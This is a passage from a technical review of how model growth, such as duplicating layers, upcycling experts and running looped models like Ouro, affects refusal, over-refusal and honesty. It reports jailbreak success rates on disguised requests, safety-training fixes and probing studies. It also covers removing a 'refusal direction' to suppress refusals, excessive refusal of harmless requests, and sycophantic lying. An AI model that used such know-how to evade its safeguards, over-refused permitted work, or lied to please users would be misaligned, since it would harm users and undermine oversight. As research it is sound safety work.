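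Azizi and colleagues found that, among readable replies, refusal of plain harmful requests increased with the number of passes. Running fewer passes weakened refusal more than it weakened the model's internal ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Their results on disguised requests conflict with those of Wang, Qi and colleagues. When Azizi and colleagues tested a few simple, fixed disguises on the reasoning versions of Ouro, the rates of harmful help were highest after a single pass. The two groups used different attacks, judges and versions of the models, and it is unclear which of these explains the conflict. The evidence does not show that extra passes always make a model easier to attack.

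### Extra passes and over-refusal

Azizi and colleagues found that Ouro-1.4B refused 40% of harmless requests after one pass and 15% after four, while its refusals of harmful requests rose from 66% to 89%. The extra passes helped it tell the two kinds of request apart. A fixed push toward refusal on each pass should have increased refusals of harmless requests too, so each pass looks more like a correction toward a separate target for each kind.

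Wang, Qi and colleagues got mixed results on over-refusal. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the smaller model's rate fell from 14.4% after one pass to 10.0% after four. On OR-Bench-Hard, a larger collection of harmless requests that models often refuse, it rose from 4.0% to 10.1%. The larger model's rate barely changed on XSTest and rose from 3.6% to 11.0% on OR-Bench-Hard. The extra passes may have made both models more inclined to refuse, which would explain the increases on OR-Bench-Hard. But the poor quality of replies after one pass could also explain them, since a confused answer does not count as a refusal.

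The changes do get smaller with more passes. For disguised requests, the smaller model's attack success rate rose by 19 points with the second pass and 13 with the third, then fell by less than one with the fourth. The larger model's rate changed by 22 points with the second pass and by less than 3 with each later pass. This levelling off also fits a correction better than a fixed push, although Ouro's training may have caused it by teaching the models to complete their computation within four passes.

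### Safety training and the number of passes

Safety training done at one number of passes does not reliably carry over to other numbers. Wang, Qi and colleagues first trained Ouro on examples of safe answers, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. Both steps scored only the output of the fourth pass. The average attack success rate across all the disguised requests and numbers of passes fell from 50.4% to 21.1% in the smaller model and from 65.7% to 44.9% in the larger one.

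Those averages combine very different results. In the smaller model, disguised requests succeeded 2.7% of the time after two passes and 35.4% after four, even though the training had targeted the fourth pass. But after two passes the model also refused 63.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% after four.

The larger model became worse at resisting plain harmful requests. After four passes, their success rate rose from 28.3% before training to 54.3% after it. Some of this rise may come from the scoring. The examples of safe answers taught the model to sketch a possible answer and check whether it was acceptable before replying. In one published case, the classifier counted the attack as a success although the reply ended in a refusal. A harmful sketch that the user can read is still a failure, but it differs from full compliance.

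Averaging the DPO training over all four passes did not help. Attack success was 21.9% for the smaller model and 45.2% for the larger one, about the same as when training targeted only the last pass.

Wang, Qi and colleagues therefore designed SafeBridge, a method that gives the second, third and fourth passes their own small sets of trainable parameters. These rescale and shift each layer's output, and add only about 0.02% to the model's parameter count. SafeBridge also feeds the state after the second pass directly into later passes, because the second pass had tended to behave more safely. Training uses answers labelled safe or unsafe, puts extra weight on whichever pass does worst, and penalizes declines in safety from one pass to the next.

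With SafeBridge, the average success rate of disguised requests fell to 4.6% in the smaller model and 9.9% in the larger one. After four passes, the smaller model refused 6.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest and the larger one refused 10.4%, slightly below the original models' rates. But after two passes, the smaller model still refused 51.6% of them. Attackers who could try a version of the attack prepared for each number of passes still succeeded with about a quarter of harmful requests on the larger model.

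The separate numbers for each pass seem to help the model resist attacks. In a smaller test on Ouro-1.4B, removing them raised average attack success from 4.4% to 15.4%. Plain repetition gives a developer no such control, because the copy has the same weights as the original. If the developer later trains the copies separately, each can adapt to its own position, but not necessarily in a safe direction.

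Azizi and colleagues tried the simpler approach of picking the number of passes at random for each training example. Standard safety training made Ouro-1.4B refuse 87% of harmless requests after one pass. Random selection reduced this to 59% and left mathematical ability after four passes unchanged. That rate is still far too high for normal use, but the improvement supports training a model at the depths at which it will run.

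### Why an ordinary duplicated model may behave differently

During training, Ouro's layers learned to accept their own output as input. When layers are duplicated in an ordinary model without further training, the copied block receives vectors of a kind it has never had to process, and the layers after it receive altered input. Repetition could therefore damage refusals in an ordinary model even if it does not damage them in Ouro.

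The Ouro tests also stopped at four passes, the number used in training. Duplicating layers adds computation beyond what the model learned to use, so a fifth or sixth pass would be a closer comparison than running only one or two, which leaves out computation the model learned to rely on. Kapl and colleagues note that even looped models often get worse when run for more passes than they had in training, so the trend in safety might reverse there too. Ouro also repeats its entire stack, while developers who duplicate layers usually choose a block from the middle.

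Refusals in Ouro, a looped model, may not predict refusals in ordinary models. Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model. It kept 89% of the original gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, but only 63% of its accuracy in mathematics. In the reasoning version of Ouro-1.4B, which is similar in size, cutting the number of passes to one reduced the refusal gap more than it reduced mathematical ability. The comparison is limited because removing layers is not the same as repeating them, and only about a third of the cut-down Qwen model's replies to harmful requests were free of broken text.

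There is even less indirect evidence about honesty. The two 2026 studies of Ouro tested whether the models gave harmful help or refused, but not whether they would state something they believed to be false.

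## How do identical copies come to differ?

Copied neurons receive the same updates as their originals, so they stay identical unless the developer makes them unequal. Copied experts diverge more easily because the router can send them different tokens. If a model's refusals or honest answers depend on a copied part, they may change as the copies diverge.

### Why copied neurons stay identical

In the earlier example, a neuron had the value 3 and an outgoing weight of 2.0. Suppose it gets this value by multiplying an input of 1.5 by an incoming weight of 2.0. After duplication, each copy has an incoming weight of 2.0 and an outgoing weight of 1.0, and together they still contribute 6.

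To update a weight, training calculates its gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. It then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction. If g is the rate at which the loss rises with the output, then for each copy

gradient of the incoming weight = g × outgoing weight × input

gradient of the outgoing weight = g × value of the neuron.

Suppose the correct output is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, so that g = 6 − 5 = 1. Each incoming weight has a gradient of 1 × 1.0 × 1.5 = 1.5, and each outgoing weight has a gradient of 1 × 3 = 3. With a learning rate (the multiplier that sets the step size) of 0.01, both copies end up with an incoming weight of 1.985 and an outgoing weight of 0.97. They are still identical, so their gradients will be identical at every later step too.

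Yu and colleagues derive this result for whole weight matrices and call it a symmetry lock. While the lock holds, the layer can compute only what the original layer could, even though it has twice as many neurons. Random sampling of the training text does not break the lock, because both copies process the same text. Muon, a newer training method, adjusts each matrix of updates to make its columns less alike. Yu and colleagues show that the lock holds under Muon too, because the adjustment keeps identical columns identical.

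### Unequal weights and the Adam optimizer

If the developer instead splits the outgoing weight into 1.5 and 0.5, the output stays the same, but the gradients of the incoming weights become 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 and 1 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. After one step of plain gradient descent, the incoming weights are 1.9775 and 1.9925, and the copies have begun to separate.

Most language models are trained with Adam or a close variant, AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and divides it by their typical size. On the first step this gives 2.25/2.25 for one copy and 0.75/0.75 for the other, so both incoming weights fall by 0.01, to 1.99, and the difference between the gradients has no effect. The same cancellation happens on later steps as long as one copy's gradients remain a fixed multiple of the other's. It is not quite exact, because Adam adds a tiny constant to the divisor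 to avoid dividing by zero.

The gradients of the two copies' incoming weights don't remain a fixed multiple of each other for long, because Adam also changes the outgoing weights. It lowers both by 0.01, to 1.49 and 0.49, so the ratio between them rises from 3 to about 3.04. The gradients of the incoming weights depend on that ratio, so the multiple no longer cancels exactly in Adam's averages. In a real layer, each neuron has many outgoing weights. Equal steps change the smaller set by a larger proportion, and the two copies gradually come to influence the next layer differently.

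Experiments confirm that unequal weights help under AdamW. Yu and colleagues compared several ways of doubling the neurons inside each expert of their 2.5-billion-parameter model, halfway through 200 billion tokens of training. The final losses were:

| Method | Final loss |
|---|---|
| No growth | 2.3673 |
| Equal copies | 2.3276 |
| Equal copies with opposite noise added to each | 2.3256 |
| Outgoing weights split in random proportions | 2.3234 |
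| Outgoing weights split 1:2 | 2.3180 |
| SPARKLING | 2.3153 |
| Larger size from the start | 2.3096 |

Splitting the weights 1:2 instead of equally closed more than half of the gap to the model that was the larger size from the start. Even with equal splitting, some copies probably stopped being identical. If every pair had stayed identical, the grown model could have computed only what the original could, yet its loss ended 0.04 lower. Small rounding differences may have separated some pairs. However, duplication also changes how far each training step moves the output, which could have lowered the loss even if every pair stayed identical.

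### Treating the copies differently on purpose

SPARKLING, Yu and colleagues' method, leaves the copied weights equal to the originals but makes the optimizer update them differently. When a developer grows a model partway through training, Adam already has running averages for every original weight. If the developer gives the copies the same averages, or resets all the averages to zero, the originals and copies still receive identical updates. SPARKLING keeps the averages for the original weights and resets only those for the copies.

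For example, suppose an original weight and its copy both receive a gradient of 2.0, and Adam computes each weight's new average gradient as 0.9 times the old average plus 0.1 times the new gradient. If the original's average was 1.0, it becomes 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 1.1. The copy's average starts at zero, so it becomes 0.2. The two weights then take steps of different sizes, even though they had the same value and gradient.

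SPARKLING also raises the learning rate for the copies alone, to 1.3 times its current value over 250 steps, and then lets it decline. Raising it for the original weights too gave a worse final loss of 2.3193. The model grown with SPARKLING averaged 60.30 on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 58.96 for the model grown with equal copies and 59.64 for one trained at the larger size from the start. It needed 20% less computation than the model trained at the larger size from the start.

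### Why a little noise may not be enough

Adding opposite noise to the two copies lowered the final loss by only 0.002, which is surprising because noise is the usual advice for separating copied neurons. Research on the loss landscape suggests why noise may work poorly. Each point in this landscape is one setting of all the network's weights, and its height is the loss. At a critical point, every gradient is zero. Such a point may be a local minimum, where the loss rises in every direction, or a saddle point, where it falls in some directions.

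In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari proved that, in networks with one hidden layer, duplicating a neuron turns a critical point of the smaller network into a line of critical points in the larger one. By the formulas above, splitting the parent's outgoing weight into two parts only multiplies the gradients of the incoming weights by those parts, so if the parent's gradients average to zero over the training data, the copies' gradients do too. Gradients are also small near the line, so training can slow down there for a long time, which is called a plateau. In 2021, Yaoyu Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks as the embedding principle, which holds that the loss landscape of a wide network contains all the critical points of narrower ones.

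Noise moves the copies slightly off this line, but they may not keep moving apart. If one copy's incoming weight rises by a small amount and the other's falls by the same amount, the two changes in output nearly cancel. The remaining change depends on the curvature of the neuron's function. If the neuron squared its input, for example, weights of 3.1 and 2.9 applied to an input of 1 would give 9.61 + 8.41 = 18.02, instead of 18 for two weights of 3. Training pushes the copies further apart when this small change lowers the average loss, and back together when it raises the loss.

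Randomness in training can also draw copies together, an effect that Feng Chen, Daniel Kunin and colleagues called stochastic collapse in 2023. When two neurons are almost identical, the difference between their updates is roughly proportional to the distance between them. Each batch of data therefore in effect multiplies that distance by a factor, which varies because each batch gives slightly different gradients. If one batch multiplies the distance by 1.5 and the next by 0.5, the average factor is 1, but the distance shrinks to 0.75 of what it was. If this continues, the copies become more and more alike. Collapse happens only when the randomness is strong compared with whatever is pulling the copies apart, and a high learning rate makes it more likely.

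This theory mostly concerns plain gradient descent, and a language model is usually not at a critical point when a developer grows it in the middle of training. Its neurons still have large gradients, so they keep changing, but each copy changes together with its original. The theory does explain why a developer cannot assume that a small random difference between a copy and its original will grow.

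### Copied layers separate without help

Duplicated layers can diverge during training because they sit at different positions in the stack, so they receive different inputs and gradients from the first step.

In the function-preserving version, the copied weights start to diverge slightly later. The new layer's output projections are zero, and the gradient of an incoming weight is proportional to the outgoing weight, so at first only the output projections change. Once they are no longer zero, the rest of the layer begins to change too, but differently from the original layer.

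### How copied experts separate

Copied experts can also receive identical updates if the router always selects both copies and gives them equal weight. According to Dwivedi and colleagues, random offsets in the router, load balancing, and differences in the data each copy processes prevent this.

In the simplest case, the router selects one expert per token. Suppose an expert scores 2.000 for a token and its copy scores 2.001 because of the random offset. The copy then receives every token its parent would have received, and the parent learns nothing because it receives none. Load balancing corrects this by lowering the offset of an expert that receives too many tokens and raising the offset of one that receives too few. Eventually the parent scores higher than the copy and receives the tokens instead.

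The two experts have now learned from different batches of text, so their weights differ. Their router weights also differ, and the choice between them begins to depend on the token. These differences tend to grow, because different routing leads to different updates, which make the routing differ further.

When the router selects several experts per token, both copies of an expert may process the same tokens at first, as in the earlier example where the router chose both copies of expert A. This probably makes them diverge more slowly until load balancing sends some tokens to only one of them.

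Dwivedi and colleagues found that making the copies different at the start did not help. They tried ten ways of altering the copied experts and ten ways of altering their router weights, in a model with about 1 billion parameters that grew from 32 to 64 experts. Plain copying gave a final loss of 2.7686. A small amount of noise in the experts left the loss unchanged, and the best of all the alterations lowered it by less than 0.001. Larger alterations raised the loss, for example to 2.7704 when they replaced 30% of the columns in the copied matrices with random values.

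The reason seems to be that altering a copy damages what it has already learned. Across 65 runs, models with higher loss immediately after growth usually had higher final loss (rank correlation 0.80). Copied experts gain little from extra differences because routing already separates them. Copied neurons have no router, so the developer has to make them differ.

### How much training the copies need

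Dwivedi and colleagues judge the outcome by gap closure, which compares the grown model with two others that process the same number of tokens. The smaller one keeps the original number of experts, and the larger one has the increased number from the start. Gap closure is 0% if the grown model only matches the smaller model and 100% if it matches the larger one.

They first trained a model with 32 experts for about 50,000 steps, then grew it to 64 experts and continued training for different lengths of time. When the continued training was a tenth as long as the original training, the loss was 2.850 for the smaller model, 2.833 for the grown one and 2.801 for the larger one. The grown model had therefore closed 0.017/0.049, or 34.7%, of the gap between the other two. This share rose to 84.3% when the continued training was half as long as the original, and to 98.0% when it was equally long.

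The exact pace at which the gap closes is uncertain. At a quarter of the original budget, the gap closed by 64.0% in this experiment but by 26.5% in another comparison in the same paper, which used the same method and model size. Both reached 98.0% at the full budget. The result also depended on which experts were copied. At the full budget, copying every expert once closed 78% of the gap, while making more copies of the experts to which the loss was most sensitive closed 98%.

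High gap closure is indirect evidence that the copies have come to differ. If all the copies had stayed identical, the grown model would have little advantage over its parent, so high closure means that many copies have become different in useful ways. It doesn't show how different they are, or whether every pair differs.

Some abilities also took longer than others to catch up. Dwivedi and colleagues grew a model from 7 to 13 billion parameters and then continued training it. When this continued training was half as long as the original training, the grown model already matched the larger model it was compared with on common-sense benchmarks. But on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the grown model scored 28.0 and the larger one 33.8. After twice as much continued training, the BBH scores were 43.8 and 45.0. Average loss matched the larger model's at both points, so it would not have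 revealed the delay in reasoning.

Copies of a dense model seem to need more training than copies of experts. Dwivedi and colleagues compared expert upcycling with sparse upcycling at four ratios of selected to total experts. Expert upcycling came close to the larger model each time. Sparse upcycling did worse than even the smaller MoE model, sometimes slightly and sometimes by a lot. This makes sense because expert upcycling starts with experts that already differ and only has to separate each one from its copies. Sparse upcycling has to turn copies of a single MLP into a full set of experts.

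### Measuring the difference between copies

In *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains*, Cao, Wang and Aletras (2026) directly measured how differently two copies of the same MLP changed during training. They started with two dense models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, and gave each upcycled layer three experts: the original MLP, a copy for biomedical text and a copy for legal text. They then trained the models on about 393,000 examples from each field.

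They calculated the cosine similarity between the changes in the biomedical expert's weights and the changes in the legal expert's. A similarity of 100% means both experts changed in the same direction, and 0% means the directions were unrelated. Measuring the changes is more informative than comparing the final weights, which would look similar because the experts started identical.

When training updated all the experts on both fields, the similarity between experts was 36.83% for Llama and 31.06% for Qwen. When training updated each expert only on its own field, and changed no other weights except the router's, the similarity was 0.59% for Llama and 0.76% for Qwen. The experts started as exact copies in both cases, so the gap came from how they were trained.

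The router also contributed to the difference. In the ordinary version, it started with random weights, and after training it selected the expert intended for the text's field 63% to 70% of the time. Random selection would have included that expert about 67% of the time, because the router selected two of the three experts. In the restricted version, Cao and colleagues first trained the router on 256 examples from each field and 256 general ones. It then selected the intended expert for 90% to 98% of biomedical and legal texts.

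The restricted version also kept the models' general abilities. The original Llama model averaged 67.79 on ten general benchmarks. The upcycled model exactly matched the original before training, but ordinary training, which changed all the weights, lowered its average to 52.77. Copying probably did not cause this drop, because ordinary training on the same data lowered the dense model's average to 51.60 without any copies. With restricted updates, which left most of the weights fixed, the upcycled model averaged 68.82.

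*Router Upcycling* (Ran, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that plain copies can remain similar for a long time. The researchers turned a dense model with 0.5 billion parameters into one with eight experts per layer and trained it on 100 billion tokens. In the last layer, the average weight that the router gave each expert for computer code ranged only from 0.109 to 0.135, compared with 0.125 for equal use. These averages could hide differences between individual tokens, but they show little specialization by subject.

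Ran and colleagues then built a router from parts of the model's own attention layers instead of starting with random weights. This router weighted the experts much less evenly. For mathematical text, it gave one expert an average weight of 0.282 and another only 0.050. The similarity between the experts' outputs also fell, but by at most about 4% in any layer. Sending tokens to different experts therefore did not make the experts themselves very different, at least within 100 billion tokens.

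### Copies of heavily trained models

The parent's training also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Liew, Kato and Takase (2025) trained dense models for different lengths of time, turned them into MoE models with identical experts, and continued training. The longer the dense model had trained, the lower the MoE model's loss started, but the more slowly it fell.

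They fitted a formula to these results. For a model with eight experts that selects two per token, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training is proportional to

D₁^(−0.043) × D₂^(−0.085 + 0.0008 ln D₁),

where D₁ is the number of tokens before upcycling and D₂ the number after it. The term with ln D₁ makes the second exponent weaker as D₁ grows. If the dense model trained on 10 billion tokens, doubling D₂ reduces this part of the loss by about 4.5%. If it trained on 2 trillion tokens, the reduction is about 4.2%.

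That slowdown is small, but its size is uncertain. In a separate fit for a dense model with 0.1 billion parameters, the coefficient for it was about ten times as large. More training before upcycling still gave a better model for the same amount of training afterward. The slowdown therefore reduces the benefit of further training but doesn't make a heavily trained parent a bad choice.

Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a heavily trained MLP diverge less easily because they are already close to their best weights. This fits the theory of critical points, since a well-trained parent is closer to a critical point and its copies have smaller gradients. However, they offer this only as an intuition. They measured the loss, not the distance between experts, and say the slowdown has no theoretical explanation yet. If they are right, copies of a public model that has had long pretraining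 and safety training should separate relatively slowly.

### What separation could mean for refusal and honesty

Copies may stay redundant, diverge slowly or diverge quickly, depending largely on the training recipe. None of these studies measured refusal, over-refusal or honesty, so we can only infer the effect on those properties.

If two identical neurons help produce refusals, neither is a backup for the other, because any update that weakens one weakens the other by the same amount. Training can also change the output faster with two copies than with a single neuron. In the first example, if the incoming weights stay the same, one Adam step lowers the original neuron's outgoing weight from 2.0 to 1.99 and its contribution from 6 to 5.97. With two copies, both outgoing weights fall from 1.0 to 0.99, and their combined contribution drops to 5.94.

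Separating the copies quickly carries a different risk. SPARKLING leaves the original neurons on their old training schedule and changes the copies more strongly. Each original now supplies only half of the old contribution, and its copy supplies the other half. If the copy changes enough, the refusal could weaken even though the original neuron has barely changed.

Cao and colleagues kept one copy intact by freezing the original expert. Whether the model still refuses harmful requests depends on the router and on how much the other selected expert changes the result. For example, a request for help with poisoning someone might look like biomedical text. The router could then combine the original expert with the biomedical one, whose training may have included many questions about drugs and no examples of refusals.

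## Which parts of a model carry refusal and honesty, and do they get copied?

Growth duplicates a disposition only if the copied part helps to produce it. In dense models, researchers have traced refusal mainly to the MLPs, with some concentration in the middle layers. They disagree about which parts produce refusal in MoE models, and they know much less about honesty.

### The refusal direction

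Researchers often look for refusal inside a model by averaging the residual stream over many harmful requests and subtracting its average over many harmless ones. The difference is a direction in the stream. If the stream had only two entries and the averages were (4, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (3, 0), and only the first entry would help tell the two kinds of request apart.

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in each model they studied. Removing it from the stream stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In the earlier example of repeated layers, *s* was a position along such a direction.

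*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two findings from 2025 that complicate the earlier account. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. A grown model might likewise recognize harmful requests but no longer refuse them, which is a reason to test its replies as well as its internal vectors.

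The refusal direction doesn't depend on attention. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports one in ordinary transformers, in two kinds of attention-free model, and in a hybrid.

### Safety layers

The first layers of a model represent harmful and harmless requests in similar ways. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) compared the internal vectors for pairs of requests, layer by layer. Some pairs had two harmless requests, and others had one harmless and one malicious request. In the lower layers, both kinds of pair were about equally similar. Starting in the middle layers, the vectors for harmless and malicious requests quickly moved apart over several layers, and then the gap levelled off. All the safety-trained models in the study showed this pattern. Researchers call the layers where the gap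 opens "safety layers".

A probe gives each layer a score. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe℃*, a method that adds safety experts to a dense model, recorded the vector at the last token of each request after every layer. For each layer they trained a simple linear classifier, the probe, to estimate the probability *p* that the request was harmful. They then tested it on requests it had not seen. Its loss on each one was

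−log *p* for a harmful request

−log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one.

Sun, Xu and colleagues treated the layers whose probes had the lowest loss as the safety-critical ones. For example, if the probe for an early layer assigns harmful requests a 0.6 probability of being harmful and harmless requests a 0.4 probability, its average loss is 0.51. If the probe for a middle layer assigns them 0.95 and 0.05, its average loss is 0.05.

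A low loss at a layer shows that information about harm is in the stream after that layer, but not that the layer added it. The stream is a running total, so whatever layer 10 adds is normally still present at layer 15. A developer who copied the layer with the lowest loss might therefore copy one that contributes little to refusals.

### Is refusal spread over many layers?

A 2026 replication of the work by Arditi and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found the most effective direction at layer 12 of 32. However, intervening in every layer except layer 12 suppressed refusal about as completely as intervening in all of them. This suggests that many layers carry refusal and none of them is indispensable.

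That interpretation may overstate the result. Intervening in the later layers also removes whatever layer 12 added to the residual stream, so the experiment shows that the refusal signal is present at many depths, but not that the model would keep refusing if training damaged the layers that produce the signal.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, treating the refusal mechanism in current models as a single point of failure. It proposes training models to have several refusal directions, each able to trigger a refusal without the others. The two views are compatible if many layers carry the same signal, because disrupting that signal then affects them all. Copying a layer wouldn't help much, because an identical copy may strengthen the signal but doesn't add an independent one.

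### Which weights produce refusals

Experiments that move weights between models give better evidence about copying than probes do, because weights are what a developer copies. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, took a safety-trained model with 28 layers and the model it was made from. They replaced some of the original model's weights with the safety-trained ones and counted refusals. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and the original answered, and 100 harmless requests chosen to reveal over-refusal:

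| Weights taken from the safety-trained model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention parts, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| Five middle layers | 8 | 0 |
| MLPs in layers 8 to 11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLPs carried far more of the refusals than the attention parts did. They also hold about seven times as many weights in this model, so the result doesn't mean that an average MLP weight matters more. The MLPs carried most of the over-refusal too, so a developer who copies them copies both behaviors.

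Layers 8 to 11, counted from zero, were the strongest four-layer block. Zong and colleagues also ran six searches, using three sets of harmful requests for each of two pairs of models. They added one block of MLPs at a time, and this block came first in all six searches. Two details weaken that agreement. In two of the searches, the block only tied for the most refusals and was chosen by a count of other safe answers. In the second pair, based on Llama-3.1-8B, no single block produced more than 2 refusals on 30 requests, although all the MLPs together produced 21 on one of the sets.

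Refusal in these models therefore seems to depend on many parts working together. In the larger test, the two halves of the network separately produced 24 and 44 refusals, while the complete safety-trained model refused all 100 requests by design. Adding more safety-trained weights did not always increase refusals. When Zong and colleagues added the blocks of MLPs one at a time in this test, the last block, layers 0 to 3, lowered the number of refusals from 64 to 61. This drop could be chance, but in five of the six searches on the smaller sets, adding a block also reduced refusals at some step. A second copy of a refusal-related layer may therefore not make a model refuse more.

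### Safety experts or topic experts?

In an MoE model, the effect of copying depends on which experts process harmful requests. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed *MESA* to spread safety over more experts because they think it is concentrated in a few. They found that safety-related questions used a narrow subset of experts, while general questions used a broad range.

*Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives a rough size for the cluster. Its defence retrains the experts whose activity differs most between kinds of request. Selecting about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer, or 6 to 10 of the 64 in OLMoE, gave the best balance. Selecting fewer left the model less safe, and selecting more increased over-refusal and reduced general ability. This range is the number of experts worth retraining, which may differ from the number that take part in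 refusals.

In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue instead that routing mainly follows the topic of a request. On a scale where 0 means identical, routing differed by about 0.10 between harmful requests and harmless ones of the same topic and structure, and by 0.23 to 0.24 between random pairs. They also found that a model's safety behaviour could change substantially while its routing barely changed.

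The matched comparison suggests that some of the evidence for clustering reflects the topic of the requests rather than their harmfulness. Collections of harmful requests are full of weapons, drugs and hacking, while collections of harmless ones contain recipes and homework. An expert that specializes in chemistry would then look like a safety expert because it is active on more of the harmful requests. Topic doesn't explain everything, though, since the harmful and harmless requests in matched pairs were still routed somewhat differently.

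Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) take a third position in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a few experts stood out on harmful requests when they counted only the highest-scoring expert for each token, but most of this apparent concentration disappeared when they counted all four experts the model selects. Counting all four matters because the model gives them nearly equal weight, with the first getting only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth.

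Marbut and colleagues also found that the experts' outputs contained much but not all of the refusal signal. The rest lay in the attention parts and in what earlier layers had added to the stream. The share outside the experts seemed to grow when the model had safety instructions in its system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message. They suggest that the experts store refusals learned in training, while attention brings in refusals that the instructions call for. This remains a hypothesis because they did not test attention separately. It does fit the finding by Zong and colleagues that most of the learned refusal in dense models sits in the MLPs.

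The strict version of the clustering view, in which a few experts hold nearly all of a model's safety, looks weakest. A looser version, in which some experts matter more than others for refusals, is compatible with all of these findings. As a refinement, Marbut and colleagues mention that some experts may detect harmful requests while others produce the refusal. If so, routing counts would mostly identify the experts that detect harmful requests.

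### Where truthfulness is represented

Research on honesty has mostly looked for a truth direction, which separates true statements from false ones as the refusal direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for truth generalized well beyond their training statements, and that more capable models represented truth more consistently when a statement was negated.

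Later results depend heavily on the layer and the task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes in early to middle layers could separate true from false statements about the locations of cities. For arithmetic, and for statements that required counting over a longer list of cities, only probes in much later layers could do so.

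A probe can be nearly perfect on one kind of statement and still measure the wrong thing. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at different layers to tell true statements from false ones, using simple examples such as "The city of Paris is in France." From about layer 4, the probes made almost no errors. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every one backwards. They were detecting something tied to the wording of the sentence. Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms.

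Lying to please a user is harder to detect than a plain factual error. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on five types of truth, including facts, logic and ethics. They also tested them on cases where a model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one type of truth usually worked on the other types, but scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain both general and specialized truth directions.

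Post-training affects these directions. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on ordinary types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before post-training and 0.62 after. A developer who relies on a lie-detecting probe will probably need to retrain it after growth and continued training, even if the copying preserved every output.

The evidence on honesty also has a more basic problem: a model that represents a statement as false may still assert it, so we need to know which weights determine what the model says. When Ying and colleagues pushed the residual stream along the most general truth direction, the model's preference for correct answers weakened slightly, whereas pushing along the specialized directions strengthened it. The general direction may therefore reflect truth without helping to produce truthful answers. Zong and colleagues moved weights from one model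 to another and measured the change in behaviour, but there appears to be no equivalent experiment on honesty.

### Copying experts compared with copying layers

Expert upcycling copies the experts and their router weights. Dwivedi and colleagues left the attention parts, normalization weights and embeddings (the initial vectors for each token) unchanged. Their main model also alternates dense layers with MoE layers, so ten of its 20 layers had no experts to copy. If Marbut and colleagues are right, part of refusal lies outside the experts, in weights that are not duplicated. Copying does not alter those weights, but it can alter their input if the router in an earlier layer selects duplicated experts in place of others.

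Layer duplication copies a layer's attention and MLP together, so it copies everything that layer contributes to refusal. Stacking the full sequence includes every layer, but copying a block from the middle may miss some of the layers that matter for refusal. The block that Zong and colleagues found strongest for refusal begins 25% to 30% of the way through the stack and ends around 40%. Ng's best block for general ability in Qwen3.5-27B ran from about 37% to 53%, and Westerhoff and colleagues' best block in Qwen3-8B ran from about 50% to 61%. These positions are only roughly comparable across models, but a block chosen for reasoning could easily leave out much of what produces refusals.

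Duplicating other layers can affect a layer that isn't copied. That layer receives the changed output of any duplicated layers before it, and the layers after it may respond differently if a duplicated block has shifted the residual stream. In the function-preserving version, the copy of a refusal layer adds nothing to refusals until training changes its output projections.

Sparse upcycling duplicates whole MLPs, which seem to carry most of the learned refusal in dense models, but not attention layers. We can't yet tell whether methods like this copy the parts that carry honesty. Factual truth becomes readable in early to middle layers and arithmetic truth in later ones, but these findings don't show which weights a developer would need to copy.

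### A blind spot in choosing which experts to copy

Developers who copy only some experts need a way to rank them. Dwivedi and colleagues got their best results with a score based on gradients. To score an expert, they calculate the gradient of the training loss with respect to all its weights and add up the squared entries. A high score means that small changes to the expert would change the loss a lot. They keep every expert at least once and make extra copies of the highest-scoring ones, sometimes several of each.

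The score depends on the text used to calculate it. If an expert handles both ordinary text and harmful requests, its gradient is

*g* = *f*₁*m*₁ + *f*₂*m*₂,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of all tokens that it processes from each source, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average gradients on those tokens. Suppose the expert processes 3% of all tokens as ordinary text, with an average gradient of length 1. Harmful requests supply one token in 100,000, and their average gradient is ten times as long. The ordinary text then contributes 0.03 to the gradient and the harmful requests contribute 0.0001, about 0.3% as much. The expert's rank depends almost entirely on its ordinary work, however important it is for refusals.

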